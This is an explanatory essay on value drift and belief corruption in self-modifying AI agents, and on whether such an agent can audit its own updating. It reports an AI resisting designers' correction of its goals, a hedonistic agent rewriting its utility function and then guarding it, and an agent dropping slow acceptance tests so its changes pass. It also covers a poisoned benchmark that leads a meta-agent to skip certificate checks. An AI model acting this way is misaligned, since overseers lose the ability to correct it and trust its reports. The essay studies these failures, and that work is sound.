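# Value Drift and Belief Corruption in Self-Modifying Agents: Can an Agent Audit How It Updates Its Own Beliefs?

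## Agents that rewrite the way they learn

A self-modifying agent can change the parts of itself that determine its later behavior. These parts may be program code, stored memories, written instructions or, in a neural network, the numerical weights learned in training. Such changes can improve the agent, but they can also damage the process by which it forms beliefs and values. An agent checking for this damage has to rely on faculties that the damage may have impaired.

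An agent's *beliefs* are about how the world is, and it may hold them with more or less confidence. Its *values* rank the outcomes it could bring about. Its *update mechanism* is the process by which it revises its beliefs, its values or its way of learning. *Self-modification* is any action by which an agent changes its own later policy (its rule for choosing what to do), values, beliefs or update mechanism. This definition is deliberately broad, and includes a note that an agent writes into its own memory if the note changes what the agent does later. The *successor* is whatever carries on after the change, either a later version of the same agent or a new agent that it has built. The *checker* is whatever judges whether the change was sound, such as a test suite, a human reviewer or the agent itself reasoning about the change.

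The idea of machines that improve machines goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which means relying on the machine's own report. Later theorists tried to rely on proof instead of good behaviour. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines may rewrite their own software once they have proved the rewrite useful.

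Good was speculating, but AI companies now do part of what he described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, and people still chose the goals. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model, Claude, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI that "leads" makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and did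 none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

Outsiders can confirm the trend only roughly. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

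Supervision matters most here. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid", given the uncertainty about alignment (whether AI systems will pursue what their makers intend). But Claude already does some of the checking. One Claude model reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge, and another decides whether a Claude coding session succeeded. By Anthropic's own retrospective analysis, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is a good reason to use it. Still, the author and reviewer come from the same family of models, so they may well share blind spots.

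### Three levels of change

An agent can change what it does, how it learns, or how it changes the way it learns. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from October, labels these levels *h*, *B* and *U*.

Ordinary machine learning needs only a policy *h* and an inductive bias *B*. The system learns *h* from experience *E*, but any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so it also needs *B*, a set of preferences that picks one rule over the others. In practice, *B* consists of learning choices such as the training objective, the rule for selecting training data and the optimisation procedure, which human designers usually fix in advance. Some existing methods, such as automated searches for good learning settings, revise parts of *B*, but the procedure they use to make these revisions stays the same.

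That procedure is *U*, the function that revises *B*. In recursive self-improvement *U* can change too. Pu and colleagues write one cycle, numbered *t*, as two equations:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

In the first equation, the learning process $\mathcal{A}$, under the current choices $B_t$, turns the old policy and new experience into a new policy. In the second, $U_t$ takes the current learning choices, the new policy and feedback $F$ (how well the agent has performed and how earlier attempts at improvement went), and returns new learning choices and a new version of itself. The update mechanism, as defined above, includes both the learning process with its choices $B$ and the function $U$.

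In their survey, Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches it has not tested, and they describe three versions of it.

The simplest version notices the habit and writes itself an instruction to run the tests before submitting. It tries the instruction on coding tasks it has set aside for this purpose and keeps it if the results are good. This changes only *h*, so the agent behaves differently but learns exactly as before.

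Another version starts from the same diagnosis and edits the prompt that selects its training data, so that more of the examples show a missed test and its correction. $U_t$ arrives at the new rule by counting failures and proposing a single adjustment, which the agent evaluates with a trial training run. This changes *B*, and every policy the agent learns from now on will come from a different mix of examples.

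The recursive version revises the procedure that produced that adjustment. The proposed procedure searches among several candidate selection rules, whereas the old one went directly from failure counts to a single new rule. The agent runs trial cycles of improvement with the proposed procedure. If the resulting policies are better for the same total budget, that procedure becomes $U_{t+1}$ and makes the next revision of *B*.

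The level of a change depends on its function. A prompt that steers work on a task belongs to *h*, while a prompt that governs how the agent selects or constructs its updates belongs to *B*. Both are text, so somebody reading the agent's files could easily mistake one for the other.

### Where the circle closes

In all three versions of the coding agent, the acceptance criteria stay fixed and come from outside the agent. This assumption is very important, but the second equation doesn't require it.

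*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the "Improver" as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Because the Improver includes evaluation, an agent that can rewrite it can also rewrite the standard for accepting the next rewrite. Suppose the coding agent's new search procedure also drops the slowest acceptance tests, because they hold up the search and rarely fail. More candidates then pass, and the recorded rate of successful improvements rises, just as it would if the new procedure really did find better rules. Pu and colleagues raise this worry about revisions to *U*, which may merely change the criteria for accepting updates without making the updates better. Whether the evaluator can be kept out of the agent's reach is a separate and partly practical question.

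A bad update can outlast its cause even when the evaluator is left alone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" edits both a task-performing agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

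Restoring an agent's original character file may not undo much of the change in its behavior. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a language-model agent a file describing it as careful, then edited the file to describe it as quick and decisive. While working under the edited file, the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories. A second model rated the decisiveness of the agent's answers at 2.0 under the original file, 7.0 under the edited file with memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift remained, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, and a reviewer who read only the character file would have missed it. The experiment used five test tasks and a model as the judge, so it shows only that this can happen.

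### Belief corruption

*Belief corruption* is a fault in the update mechanism that makes beliefs follow something other than the evidence. (Value drift is discussed below.) False beliefs have many other causes, and a small example helps distinguish them from corruption.

Each quarter, a hospital's purchasing agent buys gloves from either supplier A or supplier B. Before it chooses again, it receives ten independent inspection reports comparing the two. Each report has a two-thirds chance of favouring the better supplier. A report favouring A is therefore twice as likely if A is better than if B is, so by Bayes' rule each report for A should double the odds that A is better, and each report for B should halve them.

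Suppose the agent begins at even odds and has just chosen A. Four of the ten reports favour A and six favour B. A sound agent multiplies the odds on A by 2⁴/2⁶, which makes them 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and switches to B. An agent with a faulty updater counts every report that favours its last decision twice. The four reports for A then count as eight, the odds become 2⁸/2⁶, or 4 to 1, and the agent stays with A at 80% confidence. If it had chosen B the quarter before, the same ten reports would have left it more than 99% sure of B, even though its last choice is not evidence about gloves.

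The sound agent that switched to B may have made an ordinary error, because six reports out of ten can favour the worse supplier by chance. Its method is still right, so more reports will tend to correct the error. More reports help the faulty agent much less. If B is better, two reports in three will favour B in the long run, but as long as the agent keeps choosing A, its double counting exactly cancels that advantage.

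If supplier A bribed the inspectors, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly would still form a false belief from the bad data, but honest reports would correct it. The faulty agent forms false beliefs even when the reports are honest.

A bad starting assumption is harder to tell from corruption. Imagine a sound agent that began with an unwarranted 16 to 1 in favour of A. After the same ten reports its odds are 4 to 1, the very belief that the faulty agent holds. The two come apart only if the reports keep arriving. Here is each agent's probability that A is the better supplier, if every quarter brings four reports for A and six for B:

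| | Sound updater, even start | Sound updater, start at 16 to 1 for A | Faulty updater, even start, A chosen last |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| After one quarter | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| After two quarters | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| After three quarters | 2% | 20% | 98% |

Evidence wears down a bad starting assumption. It feeds the corrupted updater, which grows more confident each quarter on reports that run against it.

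In the survey's terms, the doubled weight is a learning choice, part of *B*, and an agent that can modify itself could correct it. To do so, *U* would have to weigh the evidence for and against the current weighting. If *U* weighs evidence the same way, and the agent's last decision was to keep the weighting, then the evidence for keeping it counts twice.

### Detecting, certifying, trusting

The question of whether an agent can audit how it updates its own beliefs is at least three questions, which may have different answers.

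The agent could detect a fault without fully understanding its updater, because one case that reveals the fault is enough. The purchasing agent, for example, could replay last quarter's reports as if it had chosen B, with everything else unchanged. If its conclusion changes, something is wrong. But the agent has to think of this test and interpret the result correctly.

An agent that passes the replay test has ruled out one defect, and only for the reports it replayed. To certify that its update mechanism has no faults, it would need an argument covering every update it might ever make, including those in situations nobody has imagined. It would also have to produce that argument with the same reasoning whose soundness is in doubt.

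To *trust a successor*, the agent must decide today whether to hand over to a system that will judge evidence the agent has never seen, perhaps by methods it cannot follow. A good record at the task does not settle this because, as Liu and colleagues stress, an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at making improvements. A certificate that the present agent is free of faults would not apply to a successor that reasons differently. But trust may not require certification, since people rely on surgeons, pilots and their own future judgment without proof that any of these is free of faults.

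## Value drift and whether a rational agent would prevent it

An agent deciding whether to hand over to a successor will want to know whether the successor will pursue the same things. *Value drift* is a change in what an agent pursues that its earlier values would not endorse and that nobody entitled to change them authorised. When developers correct a badly specified goal, the agent's old values may oppose the correction, but it isn't drift because the developers had the authority to make it. Tallam authorised the edit to the careful agent's character file, but nobody authorised the part of the shift that outlasted the edit. If the original file counts as the agent's values, that part was drift.

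### Gandhi and the pills

If somebody offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it. According to *Preference stability*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, he would refuse because he expects that taking the pill would lead him to kill, which is bad by his current values. If somebody slipped the pill into his tea instead, the change in his values would be a clear example of value drift.

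An agent can endorse a change to its values without liking the values that result. The LessWrong user erratio raises the case in which Gandhi is the only person who could kill a researcher about to finish an unfriendly AI. Suppose Gandhi concludes that taking the pill would save more lives than it would end. As a pacifist, he then endorses the change, even though he condemns the man he will become. The change therefore isn't drift, which seems right because he chose it based on his own values.

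Drift in small steps is harder to prevent. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. He accepts, because a Gandhi with 99% of his pacifism is hardly a danger to anybody, and giving the money to charity might save some lives. The buyer then repeats the offer. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, if 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of staying a pacifist. But the Gandhi at 95% decides whether to take the sixth pill, and because he cares a little less about pacifism, 90% looks acceptable to him. If each successive Gandhi tolerates a loss of five more points, he eventually becomes a murderer.

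Whether this is drift depends on which "earlier values" are the standard. The Gandhi who takes the sixth pill approves of it, but the original Gandhi doesn't. If the standard is always the version just before the change, no pill counts as drift, and a checker that compared each version of an agent only with its predecessor would pass every change. The definition therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as the last set of values approved by someone with the authority to do so. If the baseline is the original Gandhi's values, drift begins at the sixth pill.

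Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes more than five pills. It helps that the friend isn't taking the pills, so his own values won't change. Without the friend, Gandhi at 95% would still want a limit, but he would set it at 90%.

### When a change of values is a correction

People also change their values by thinking. A woman might grow up believing that the suffering of farm animals doesn't matter, then come to believe that it does after years of reading and argument. Her younger self would have rejected that conclusion, but may also have believed that people should follow good arguments and treat like cases alike. By that standard, she changed her mind in the right way.

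On one view, some apparent drift is correction. An agent's values may conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs, and freezing them would preserve those mistakes. One objection is that the agent then needs a standard for telling correction from corruption, and it's hard to say where that standard should come from.

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) criticises "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they were much smarter and more like the people they wish to be. He imagines a series of versions of himself, each of which extends his altruism a little further. The steps sound reasonable, but the end of the series looks absurd. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the proposal, imagines showing the story to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step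 and state the general rule that forbids it. Another commenter continues the scene. The human admits he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI for an upgrade, and the AI asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

The commenters consider two standards. Under the first, the agent works out where a change would eventually lead and makes it only if the outcome is acceptable by its present values. This would stop Gandhi from taking the first pill if he foresaw the rest. It would also stop a committed racist from ever accepting a version of his values from which better information had removed the racism. Under the second, the agent approves a method of reflection and accepts whatever values result. One commenter defends this standard by pointing out that a person may reject a conclusion only because he hasn't yet seen what his own values imply.

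Armstrong worries that a method of reflection could determine the outcome more than the original values do. He argues that this happens if a great many starting points lead to a handful of endpoints. A reply in the same thread is that there may be few satisfactory endpoints. Counting endpoints can't settle this, because people would converge whether reflection led them to the truth or had a strong bias of its own. In a self-modifying agent, the method of reflection is part of the update mechanism, so it may itself be faulty.

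### When the goal's terms disappear

An agent's goal can stop making sense when its beliefs change, even if the goal itself is unaltered. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" for the model of the world in which an agent predicts and evaluates results. He considers an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the motion of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms, and its goal would then refer to things that, as far as it knows, don't exist. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The LessWrong entry *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that made sense only within the old view.

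De Blanc's proposal is to translate. If $U_0$ assigns a utility to every state $o$ of the old model, the agent needs a mapping $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new utility is then the average of the old ones:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for mappings in both directions between the two models. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give a prediction as close as possible to that of the model the state came from. The two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match.

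He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

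De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. The corridor is an easy case, since the sensors pick out the right end in both models. Even here he allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might choose to stand one square short of the end, since the corridor turned out longer than it had thought. That agent could argue that it was faithful to its old goal. The definition of drift doesn't settle which reading is correct, because the old values didn't cover a five-square corridor, so an auditor has to check how the goal was translated as well as the goal itself.

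De Blanc rejects defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's own inputs. Doing so would avoid the crisis, since inputs remain the same kind of thing whatever model the agent adopts, but they are only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate them.

### The argument for goal preservation

If drift is bad by the agent's own lights, perhaps a capable agent will prevent it without anyone's help. That is the conclusion of an influential argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, holds that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

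1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goals best. In his *AGI 08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro adds that a self-improving agent will want to clarify goals that conflict, such as playing chess and playing checkers, by weighing them in a single utility function.
2. Its goals concern the future, including the time after any modification.
3. What the agent does later depends on the utility function it has later.
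4. A later self with a different utility function will usually do less for the present one.
5. The agent can foresee this.
6. It judges what it foresees by its present utility function.

An agent that fits all six will refuse to change its goals and will resist anyone else who tries to change them. Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists attempts to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

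Omohundro allows for exceptions in which the fourth premise fails. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals. A defeated military system might accept a modification that keeps some of its goals rather than be destroyed and keep none. These systems give up some of their goals because, in the circumstances, doing so best serves the goals they started with.

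Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the idea that rationality *requires* an agent to prevent value drift. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends, and argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, since the goal is no longer its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a similar, earlier account, on which a person who intends an end, but not the means he believes necessary, can become coherent again by dropping the end.

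The objection may well be right about what rationality requires, but it weakens Omohundro's prediction less. The agent decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one, and if it ranks its options by how well they serve that goal over the whole future, abandoning the goal will rank low. An agent that cared only about the present moment would not have this reason to keep its goal. Goal preservation therefore follows from a particular way of valuing the future, and the formal work on the subject is largely about identifying that way.

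### Three ways to value a future self

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved an early version of the result. In Hibbard's model, a policy chooses both an action and the next policy at every step. An agent that always chooses the best pair according to its current utility function will keep its current policy. Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

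To prove this, suppose the agent did switch because it expected strictly more from another policy. Then after some observation, that policy would have to lead to a strictly better choice than the agent would have made. But the agent by definition makes the best choice available after every observation, so no such policy exists.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that whether a rational agent would prevent value drift depends on how it calculates value. In one version of their model, the agent at step $t$ chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step, $u_{t+1}$. It predicts observations with a belief function, $\rho$. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each further step by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, so its total discounted utility is at most $1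 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

They compare three value functions. Below, $h$ is the history including the latest observation, $\pi$ is the agent's current policy, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will have after the modification. $Q$ is the value of the present choice, and $V$ is the value of everything after it.

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\text{hedonistic}}_{\pi}(h)\,\right]$$

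$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t}(h) + \gamma V^{\text{ignorant}}_{\pi}(h)\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t}(h) + \gamma V^{\text{realistic}}_{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,\right]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts as though its present policy will keep making the choices. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the new policy will make the choices after it modifies itself.

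Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The interface has a bug: the agent can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the case, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let good play earn 0.6 a step on average, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. After the command the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, so say that it earns 0.1 a step by the old standard. Suppose too that it can send the command along with an ordinary move. The three agents then value their options as follows:

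| Agent | Keep the chess goal | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that setting utility to 1 is always optimal for such an agent, whatever its original goal. The 10 in the table is 1/(1 − 0.9), the largest possible total, so no amount of good chess could exceed it. Afterwards the agent may care only about preventing anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues see this incentive in agents built to maximise the utility of each moment as it comes, as in reinforcement learning.

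The ignorant agent values the options equally, and Theorem 15 generalises this result. If two policies differ only in one self-modification, they leave the same actions and observations once the modifications are deleted from the record. The ignorant agent's forecast depends only on those actions and observations, so it gives both policies the same value. It therefore has no incentive either to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage its own circuits by accident.

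The realistic agent predicts that its later self would play badly, so it keeps the chess goal. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 16 that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. At each step of the proof, suppose the agent has chosen well so far and is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected value below that of the original policy, and an agent that chooses optimally won't pick it.

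Hibbard had shown that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified if it breaks ties that way. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Harmless rewrites remain possible, such as one that makes the same choices with faster code. The theorem guarantees good choices only in situations that the agent reaches. It also does not stop the chess agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, because this corrupts the agent's inputs without changing its goal.

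Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", given how they define its value function. They add to Omohundro's argument a clear account of what goes wrong when either of two premises fails. The hedonistic agent doesn't judge the future by its present goals, and the ignorant agent doesn't foresee what the modification will do.

### A slightly imperfect optimiser

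No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the theorem if the agent is only nearly optimal. Their "ε-optimiser" starts out with an expected utility no more than ε below the best possible. They prove that by step $t$ the value it is losing, compared with what its original policy could still achieve from there, may be as large as

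$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The formula comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when evaluated from step 1. The agent's total shortfall at step 1 is at most ε, so δ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, up to the maximum possible loss.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps. The right-hand column gives the corresponding bound for an agent that optimises perfectly but whose probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01:

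| Step | Nearly optimal choices | Perfect choices, slightly wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 1.65 |

By step 67, the nearly optimal agent may be losing the full 10, all the value available. For example, a policy could choose perfectly for 66 steps and then take useless actions forever. Discounted to step 1, the resulting loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is less than 0.01, so a nearly optimal agent may install this policy as its successor. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and that erred by no more than 0.01 in any situation, would still be within 0.01 of the best at step 67.

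Making the agent more patient only delays the problem. If γ is 0.99, the worst case reaches its maximum at step 918. If the designers cared about the far future as little as the discount factor implies, there would be no problem, because the loss measured from step 1 never exceeds ε. Tětek and colleagues think designers more likely discount for convenience, because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In that case, the agent's neglect of the distant future is a defect, and self-modification lets that defect cause real harm.

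These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't suggest that every such agent will do this badly. The table also doesn't show that wrong beliefs are worse than imperfect choices for the first 49 steps, because an ε of utility and an ε of probability are different quantities. The important difference is that only the bound for imperfect choices grows over time. A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong beliefs always does the best thing according to those beliefs, so it never picks a successor that it expects to do worse. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 a step also has a constant bound, which is 0.2 here.

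An agent that knew it was an imperfect optimiser might be more careful about rewriting itself. Tětek and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that, in their model, the agent's reasoning about its imperfection would be subject to the same error.

### What the theorems assume about belief

In all these models, a modification can replace the agent's policy, and in Everitt and colleagues' model its utility function too, but it never alters the belief function ρ. The constant 1.65 therefore doesn't show that self-modification poses little risk to an agent with faulty beliefs. The models also assume that ρ's predictions don't depend on which modifications the agent has made. Everitt and colleagues describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

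For an agent that wants to audit its own beliefs, this assumption matters most, because belief corruption is a failure of that integrity. The models don't include rewrites that damage how the agent weighs evidence, so the theorems don't apply to them.

In these models, the agent also knows exactly what each modification does. It picks a successor by name and knows what a successor with that name will do. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Gandhi's refusal depends on the same kind of knowledge, because he would take the pill despite his pacifism if he believed it was an aspirin. According to *Preference stability*, less advanced agents may likewise be unable to tell which modifications lead to which outcomes.

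The chess agent shows how corrupted beliefs can undermine an intact goal. Suppose it has written a patch for itself. Without the patch, it expects to earn 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. If the patch is harmless, it will earn 0.65 a step, or 6.5 in total. If the patch is harmful, its successor will play carelessly and earn 0.1 a step, or 1 in total. Installing the patch therefore makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 9%. The agent then receives ten independent test reports, each twice as likely to be right as wrong. Five favour "harmless" and five favour "harmful".

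If the agent starts at even odds and weighs the reports correctly, it stays at even odds. It values the patch at 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.75, and declines. If it instead has the purchasing agent's fault, it counts every report in favor of its own work twice, and the odds that the patch is harmless become 2¹⁰ to 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The agent then estimates a 3% chance of harm, values the patch at about 6.3, and installs it. It may have given up chess by doing so, even though it met every condition of the goal-preservation argument: it used the realistic value function, judged the future by its present goal, and considered how its successor would play.

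The result on slightly wrong beliefs doesn't solve this problem. Its bound holds only while the agent's probabilities stay within ε of the truth after every possible history, and it rises with ε. At γ = 0.9, the bound reaches 10, the most the agent could lose, once the probabilities are off by 0.11, so it guarantees nothing for errors that large. A fault that turns 50% into 3% is far outside the range where the bound is useful. If a modification can make the fault worse, ε is also no longer a constant.

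Hibbard noticed a related difficulty. An agent can't use its existing prediction model to find out whether a different model would predict better. If the faulty agent is offered a repaired updater, it has to use ρ to forecast the results of acting on the repaired updater's conclusions. But ρ will never forecast a better result from acting on another model's predictions than from acting on its own. Unless the agent's beliefs already include some doubt about its updater, it has no reason to accept the repair, just as Gandhi has no reason to take the pill.

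Hibbard answers that an agent improves its predictions by looking back over its history, and that the model already includes this kind of learning. The model does include it, but the rule for learning from history stays fixed. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the agent never revises *B* or *U*. Hibbard can therefore set aside the case that an audit of the update mechanism must address, in which the rule itself is faulty or open to revision.

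### What goal preservation costs

An agent that protects its goals will also protect misspecified ones. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct its original utility function. It can't treat their correction differently from an attack, because both would lead to less of what it now wants. The definition of value drift counts the correction as legitimate because the designers are entitled to make it, but the realistic value function doesn't refer to who has authority over the agent.

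The same incentive interferes with learning values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent can't begin as a blank slate, because it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. It needs some initial values, and most values would lead it to prevent any further update. The problem is worse if the agent learns while already acting on its provisional values. A household robot that for now puts tidiness first might avoid asking its owners questions if it expects the answers to make tidiness matter less. If learning means replacing the utility function, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

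Hibbard describes a way around this, due to Daniel Dewey, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability, which it revises based on the behavior it observes. Learning then changes the agent's beliefs about which values are right, while its overall goal can stay the same. But this makes the agent's values only as reliable as its updating. If the purchasing agent were built this way, its habit of double-counting would inflate the probability of whichever values it had last acted on, so belief corruption would directly cause value drift.

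Everitt and colleagues mention that self-modification can also harm an agent's beliefs. Agents need to explore by trying actions that don't look best, or they may get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Exploring usually lowers expected utility according to the agent's current estimates, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. It would then miss the observations that could have shown its estimates were wrong.

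Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI will fix its flaws "according to its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw.'" This is their reply to the hope that a smart enough system will notice and repair its own flaws. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous, because he will use those abilities for what he already wants. An AI might also discard a good trait, such as something like human curiosity, if it decided on reflection to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth.

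Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that an AI's standards for its own preferences are no more likely to be kind than the preferences themselves. This is a claim about what training produces, and someone could reject it while accepting the rest of their argument. An AI that cared about human welfare would have reason to repair whatever made it care less. But the general point holds for any values, and for beliefs too. If the chess agent reviews its decision to install the patch, it will weigh the ten reports as it did before and find no mistake.

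## Why a corrupted reasoner can pass its own check

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, saw a difficulty like the chess agent's in using reason to show that reason is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, a question that an honest man and a liar would both answer with yes.

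For agents that rewrite themselves, Reid's point becomes an argument that self-audit is impossible:

1. Every check that an agent runs on its update mechanism uses the faculties it has now.
2. Those faculties are products of the update mechanism.
3. A check that depends on a source gives no grounds for trusting that source.

If all three premises are true, no check that an agent runs on its own updating can give it grounds for trusting the result.

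An agent that gets outside help still relies on its present faculties. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking somebody's report of a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A camera could record the scene and another instrument could read the photographs, but in the end a person has to look at something. Similarly, an agent that asks a human reviewer about its updater has to read the answer and decide how much weight to give it. But the premise is only that the agent uses some of its faculties, and these may not be the damaged ones.

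An update mechanism can also produce an ability that doesn't share the mechanism's fault. The purchasing agent counts reports twice if they favour its last decision, but it can still run a calculation twice and notice that the answers differ. A defect that affects both the update mechanism and the checker is a *shared fault*. Shared faults are a serious possibility because one process shapes the whole agent, but not every fault has to be shared.

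Someone could reply that the audit concerns the update mechanism as a whole. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. An agent's entire update mechanism would be basic too, because the agent can't accept any test result without updating on it. The argument then depends on whether a source can support itself.

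### Testing perception with perception

Alston's main example is sense perception. Someone could check a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking at things, find that 97% are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. But checking the sample involves looking again, so anyone who accepts the results is already relying on perception. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from the circularity of "p, therefore p" because the conclusion isn't among the premises.

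He argues that the sample can justify the conclusion anyway. Suppose a woman is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her whenever it looks that way and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. She has to rely on perception, but she doesn't first need a justified belief that perception is reliable. She can therefore start with justified beliefs about trees and goldfinches, reason from them to the reliability of perception, and gain a justified belief she didn't have before.

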